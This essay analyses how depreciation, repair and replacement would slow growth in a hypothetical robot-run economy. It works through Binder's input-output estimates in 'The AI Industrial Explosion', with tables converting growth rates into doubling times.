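Scrapping a machine recovers very little of its cost. At $350 a tonne, a five-tonne machine tool that cost $100,000 yields $1,750 of steel, less than 2 per cent of its price. Nearly all the cost was in shaping the metal, and that work is lost when the machine is melted down.

Reconditioning preserves more of a robot's value, but the old robot is worth only the reconditioned selling price less the cost of the work. If a new robot costs $60,000, a reconditioned one sells for $30,000 and the work costs $12,000, the old robot is worth $18,000, or 30 per cent of its original price. This may still be too high for a worn-out robot, because many second-hand robots come from factories that changed models while the robots had years of use left.

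That 30 per cent is worth less the later it arrives. At a growth rate of 0.8, it is worth 7 per cent of the purchase price for a machine that lasts 1.9 years, and practically nothing for one that lasts twelve. Resale value therefore shortens the best life, which under the simple rule would fall from 1.9 years to 1.4 if every machine returned 30 per cent of its price.

This assumes that a short-lived machine leaves as much to reuse as a durable one. A robot with a thin frame and glued joints might leave only scrap. A better design might combine a sturdy frame with cheap joints that a mechanic can swap, as long as new models keep using the same frame. Even then, if the stock of machines grew at 0.8 a year, reused frames could meet only about a fifth of the demand for frames.

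### Materials, repair work and the end of growth

Short-lived machines need less material than durable ones while the economy grows fast, and more when growth slows. Suppose weight falls in line with price, so that a 1.9-year machine weighs 30 per cent as much as a 30-year one. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the short-lived machines need about 60 per cent less material each year than durable machines of the same total capacity. The two need equal amounts at a growth rate of about 0.19 a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 years. If the stock stops growing, the short-lived machines need almost five times as much material as the durable ones. The energy needed to make the materials changes in about the same way. Recycling would reduce the demand for ore, but furnaces would still have to melt the scrap.

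Light machines probably also need more repairs. Binder's formula raises depreciation as designs get thinner but adds nothing for maintenance. In the earlier comparison of fleets, maintenance cost about 2 per cent of the purchase price per 1,000 hours of use for airliners and 0.75 per cent for factory machinery. If thinner machinery had the airliners' rate and ran round the clock, its maintenance would cost another 11 per cent of its price each year. For a stock that is half machinery, that would lower growth by about five percentage points, almost a third of the 17 points that Binder expects to gain.

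Replacing machines more often also takes more installation work. In a stock growing at 0.8 a year, crews would install about 30 per cent more machines a year if each lasted 1.9 years than if each lasted 30. If the stock stopped growing, they would install 16 times as many of the shorter-lived machines. The extra work would be hard to supply if people still had to do part of it.

The best lifetime for a machine therefore depends on how fast the economy will grow while the machine is running. When a stock of machines that last 1.9 years grows at 0.8 a year, each machine builds about one copy of itself a year. If growth stopped, replacement would take 52 per cent of output, compared with 11 per cent for a stock of 30-year machines that cost 3.3 times as much and did the same work. Builders who expected a shortage of land or ore to end the boom would have to switch to more durable designs beforehand.

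## Combining the steps into a whole-economy estimate

The simple durability rule and the growth equation both treat the economy as a single stock in which a dollar of any capital can build a dollar of any other. In a real economy, spare bricks can't become lathes. Each industry can grow only if the others supply enough of what it needs, including for repair and replacement. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for this with input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other.

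### How the calculation works

An invented economy with two industries and no workers illustrates the method. One industry makes materials, and the other makes machines, including the spare parts that both industries need.

| Per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials bought | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Repair parts bought | 4 cents | 3 cents |
| Machines in use | $1.50 | $0.50 |
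| Machines to replace each year, at 8% | 12 cents | 4 cents |

Suppose the machine industry produces $1 million of machines and parts a year and buys $400,000 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce $500,000. The two industries together hold $1.25 million of machines. Of the $1 million, $50,000 goes to repair parts and $100,000 to replacements. The other $850,000 adds to the stock of machines, which grows at 0.68 a year and doubles in about 12 months. With no upkeep the stock would grow at 0.80 a year, so repair parts lower the growth rate by 0.04 and replacement by 0.08.

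No other proportions give faster growth. If the materials industry produced $600,000, the economy would waste $80,000 of materials a year and tie up another $150,000 of machines, and its stock of machines would grow at 0.60. If it produced less than $500,000, the machine makers would run short of materials.

With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the best proportions. It solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

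where *x* is the list of every industry's output. *A* gives what each industry buys per dollar of output, *D* what it has to replace each year, and *B* the capital it holds. The largest *g* for which the equation balances is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. At that rate every industry grows at the same pace and the economy reinvests all its output.

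Binder fills in the three tables from American data, and upkeep enters in a different way in each, and again through labour:

- Purchases come from the 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 kinds of goods and services. They include purchased repairs, parts and cutting tools.
- Capital comes from official figures for about 70 broad industries, split into roughly 60 types of equipment and building. Binder adds $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private firms depend on them. That raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
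- Replacement uses one official depreciation rate for equipment and one for structures in each industry. The equipment rates are mostly 10 to 20 per cent a year, and the structure rates 2 to 4 per cent.
- Robots and computing stand in for wages, including those of mechanics. For each dollar a year that an industry now pays its manual workers, it holds 10 cents of robot bodies. It also rents computing for all its workers, which requires about 5 cents of data-centre capital per dollar of pay.

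### The results

Binder calculates the growth rate for four ways of running the factories. Full production means no machine stands idle during the shifts a plant already works. Round-the-clock staffing still leaves time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

| Growth rate per year | Today's operations | Full production | Round-the-clock staffing | Every hour of the week |
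|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with everything included | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

The third row doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. The fourth assumes that equipment takes an average of one month to come into use, and buildings six months. All the rates assume that people consume nothing. With an illustrative level of consumption, the rates in the last two columns fall to 0.32 and 0.57, which give doubling times of about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

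Binder expects a robot economy to fall between round-the-clock staffing and the theoretical maximum. Downtime accounts for much of the gap between the two. In the free-labour case at the maximum, each 1 per cent of running time lost to stops lowers growth by about 1.5 percentage points, if every machine loses the same share. Stops totalling 10 per cent of the week would lower growth by about 15 points.

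### If machines wear out with use

The next table converts Binder's estimated losses from use-based wear, 2.5 and about nine points, into doubling times. Binder calculated these losses for free labour only. The last two rows apply the same losses to the rates that include all the other costs.

| | Growth, wear by age | Growth, wear by use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock staffing, free labour | 0.85 | about 0.825 | 9.8 months becomes 10.1 |
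| Every hour of the week, free labour | 1.38 | about 1.29 | 6.0 months becomes 6.4 |
| Round-the-clock staffing, all costs | 0.59 | about 0.565 | 14.1 months becomes 14.7 |
| Every hour of the week, all costs | 0.95 | about 0.86 | 8.8 months becomes 9.7 |

The size of these losses also gives an estimate of how much replacement Binder's rates already allow for. Call the average depreciation rate *d*. At today's hours the free-labour economy builds new capital at a rate of 0.61 + d, of which *d* goes to replacement. Round-the-clock staffing raises the total to 0.85 + d. If wear rose in the same proportion, the extra would be

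d × (0.85 − 0.61) / (0.61 + d)

This equals 2.5 points if *d* is about 7 per cent. The same calculation for the theoretical maximum gives a *d* of about 8 per cent. So the published growth rates are already seven or eight points lower than they would be if nothing needed replacing. The use-based test increases that deduction by a third at round-the-clock staffing and roughly doubles it at the theoretical maximum.

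### Weak points in the upkeep figures

The depreciation rates come from a slow-growing economy where people do the repairs. Lathes last a long time partly because mechanics maintain them, so they would wear out sooner if robots did that work badly or skipped it to keep building. If all the depreciation rates were twice as high, growth would fall by another seven or eight percentage points, and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to about 16.

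Averaging within industries hides the differences that matter most for spare parts. Binder has capital figures for only about 70 industries, so the estimate assigns a precision-gear plant the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of its broad industry. The method also assumes that every industry is already the right size for balanced growth. This rules out a shortage of gears, although in a real boom gear makers would have to supply the old robots as well as the new ones.

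The robot industry doesn't exist yet, so Binder models it on existing industries. Its purchases are a blend of those of machinery (40 per cent), electronics (30), vehicles (20) and electrical equipment (10), and its factories resemble car plants. This is a reasonable way to estimate the inputs for making a robot, but it gives little information about those needed to keep one working. Binder adds electricity and computing as running inputs for robots, but makes no separate allowance for joints and gears. Each robot also has to replace about four full-time workers. At 2,000 hours per worker, it must work 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, leaving 9 per cent for breakdowns, servicing and charging.

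Cheap robots limit how much wear slows growth. With round-the-clock staffing, robots and computing together reduce growth by six percentage points. In the harsh case where joint gears last eight months, replacement parts cost about a third of the price of a new robot. Even with that added cost and computing a third more expensive, growth would fall by only about two more percentage points.

In the third instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies construction delays to replacements as well as to new factories, since a steel beam takes as long to make whether or not it replaces an old one. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, a replacement that takes six months to build and install costs 35 per cent more than one available at once, because the resources tied up in it could have been growing in the meantime. The revised model still gives faster growth than the old one, 0.68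 a year against 0.63, because it also sets delays industry by industry. Neither figure includes the costlier mining and energy.

Comparing countries gives some idea of how far off the method might be. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses coarser tables to compare 18 rich countries and finds free-labour growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. The United States comes out at 0.54 on these tables, compared with 0.61 on the detailed ones. The difference of 0.29 between Germany and France is about four times the whole deduction for replacement. Some of it may come from national statisticians using different depreciation rates.

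A rough correction to Binder's 0.59 could run as follows:

| Correction | Points of growth |
|---|---|
| Wear that rises with use | −2.5 |
| Refurbishing buildings, at 3.5% a year on half the stock | −1.8 |
| Spare parts for robots | −1.0 |
| One new machine in a hundred failing beyond repair at once | −0.7 |
| Obsolescence removed from machinery rates | +2.0 |
| Total | −4.0 |

The corrected rate is 0.55 a year, so the economy doubles in 15 months instead of 14. At the theoretical maximum, the same corrections, with nine points for use-based wear, lengthen the doubling time from about nine months to ten. Purchased repairs may already include some of the refurbishment, so these corrections are probably slightly too large. The robot and early-failure figures are guesses, but doubling both would add only about two weeks to the 15 months.

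### What others have said

Few people have replied to Binder in print, and none seems to have challenged the depreciation rates. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, since the calculation assumes that robots and AI can do every job. The same limit applies to upkeep, because the tables show that the economy could sustain repairs if robots could do them but can't show that robots will be able to.

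Binder has replied to several other objections, including rising costs in services, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and regulation, but not to the objection about wear. Binder's closest reply is to people who think some tasks will be hard to automate. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Repair could be that task, but people would then have to retrain as mechanics fast enough to keep up with 20-fold growth in about five years (a little over four doublings at 14 months each).

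An engineer who had proposed a self-reproducing machine shop replied to the third instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with a much faster estimate. By this estimate, a shop staffed by people would take about a year to copy itself, but running it day and night, making its equipment less durable and shrinking everything to a fifth of its size would cut that to about five weeks. The engineer argues that most industrial processes run five times faster at that size, though ovens and electric motors don't.

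Small machines would also wear out sooner. Surfaces that rub at the same pressure and speed lose the same thickness each hour, and a part a fifth of the size has a fifth as much to lose, so it would last a fifth as long. But the smaller machine would also build five times as fast, so wear would take about the same share of its output as it does at full size. Doubling quickly would therefore protect miniature factories from wear much less than it protects ordinary ones.

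### A table for other estimates

An estimate that starts from a gross doubling time has to include all upkeep, not just the corrections to Binder. The next table collects the upkeep figures from the earlier steps for a stock that is half machinery and half buildings.

| Points of growth lost per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery wear | 4.5 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Buildings, including refurbishment | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
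| Machinery repair | 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Short-lived robot parts | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 6.9 | 14.8 | 30.0 |
| Also lost, as a share of the gross rate | 1% | 3% | 11% |

In the low case, machinery wears by 9 per cent a year, which is the car industry's rate at two shifts minus four percentage points for obsolescence. The central case assumes that the same machinery runs all year and that half its wear comes from use, which raises the rate to 14 per cent. The high case makes the same assumptions but starts from Canada's rate of 19 per cent and includes obsolescence, which raises the rate to 30 per cent.

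Buildings lose 3, 6.5 or 8 per cent. The low figure leaves out refurbishment because new buildings don't need it yet. Repairs cost 1.8 per cent of the machinery's price in the low case, 6.6 per cent at the usual hourly cost for factory machinery running all year, and 17.5 per cent at an airliner's hourly cost. The bottom row covers consumables and machines that fail when new, both of which rise with the stock's output.

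Applied to four gross doubling times, these give:

| Gross doubling time | Low upkeep | Central upkeep | High upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 13 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | about 80 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | shrinks | shrinks |

Growth stops if the gross doubling time is longer than about ten years in the low case, four and a half in the central case and two in the high case. The high case combines the worst figure for every item, so it is more of a stress test than a forecast. Its assumption that presses and furnaces have repair costs like those of airliners is especially unlikely.

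Forethought's gross estimate of the doubling time is about a year, so the central net estimate is 16 months. Half of Forethought's evidence is value added, which already excludes purchased upkeep. Allowing for that lowers the net estimate to about 15 months. The corrected version of Binder's round-the-clock estimate is also about 15 months, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates rely on American capital statistics and many of the same assumptions about wear.

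### Which input matters most

Of the upkeep items, machinery wear slows growth the most. Raising it from the central value to the high one lengthens the 16-month doubling time by almost three months. Raising repair costs in the same way adds just under two months, and so does raising the losses from consumables and early failures. The high values for buildings and robot parts add about a week each.

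An error in the gross rate can easily change the estimate more than any of these. If the gross doubling time is 15 months instead of 12, the net one is 21 months instead of 16. Downtime like the F-35's would be one cause of such an error.

Binder's own results show a similar pattern. They start from a growth rate of 0.79 per year, or a doubling time of 10.5 months, with round-the-clock staffing and with robots and computing included.

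| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Wear rises with output | 0.76 | 11 months |
| Mines and oil and gas fields need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings take a year to come into use | 0.60 | 14 months |
| Factories run as they do today | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |

Upkeep would matter even less with faster methods. The third instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a central range for growth of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months, if industries can drop offices and driver's cabs, copy the best plants and use cheaper or older designs. Another five percentage points of upkeep a year would lengthen the doubling time by about two weeks at a growth rate of 1 and three days at a growth rate of 2.

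But the same changes could also raise upkeep. In one version, industries replace machinery with cheap robot labour. Half of the industries cut the machinery they need per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double their robots and computing. Robots and computers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than presses, so each dollar of the new stock would probably need more upkeep than a dollar of today's.

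### Common errors

Four mistakes cause most of the errors in converting a gross figure to a net one, some of which make the result too high and others too low.

- Counting upkeep twice. Subtracting the central 14.8 points from Binder's 0.59, which is already net, gives a doubling time of 19 months instead of 14.
- Adding obsolescence to a model with fixed technology. Putting the four points of obsolescence back into machinery rates adds almost three weeks to the central 16 months. The mistake is far larger for assets that improve quickly, such as computers.
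- Applying geometric rates to a young stock. If machines and buildings worked at full capacity until a fixed and distant retirement date, a stock with a gross doubling time of one year would need almost no replacements, and the central 16 months would fall to under 14. The correction doesn't apply to a gross rate calculated from official capital stocks.
- Ignoring short-lived parts. In the imaginary $30,000 robot, the average part lasts 5.7 years, weighted by price, which suggests spending 18 per cent of the robot's price each year on replacements. But the gears last eight months and the frame ten years. Adding up the yearly cost of each part separately gives $12,250, or 41 per cent of the price, once the fleet is old enough for all its parts to be wearing out.
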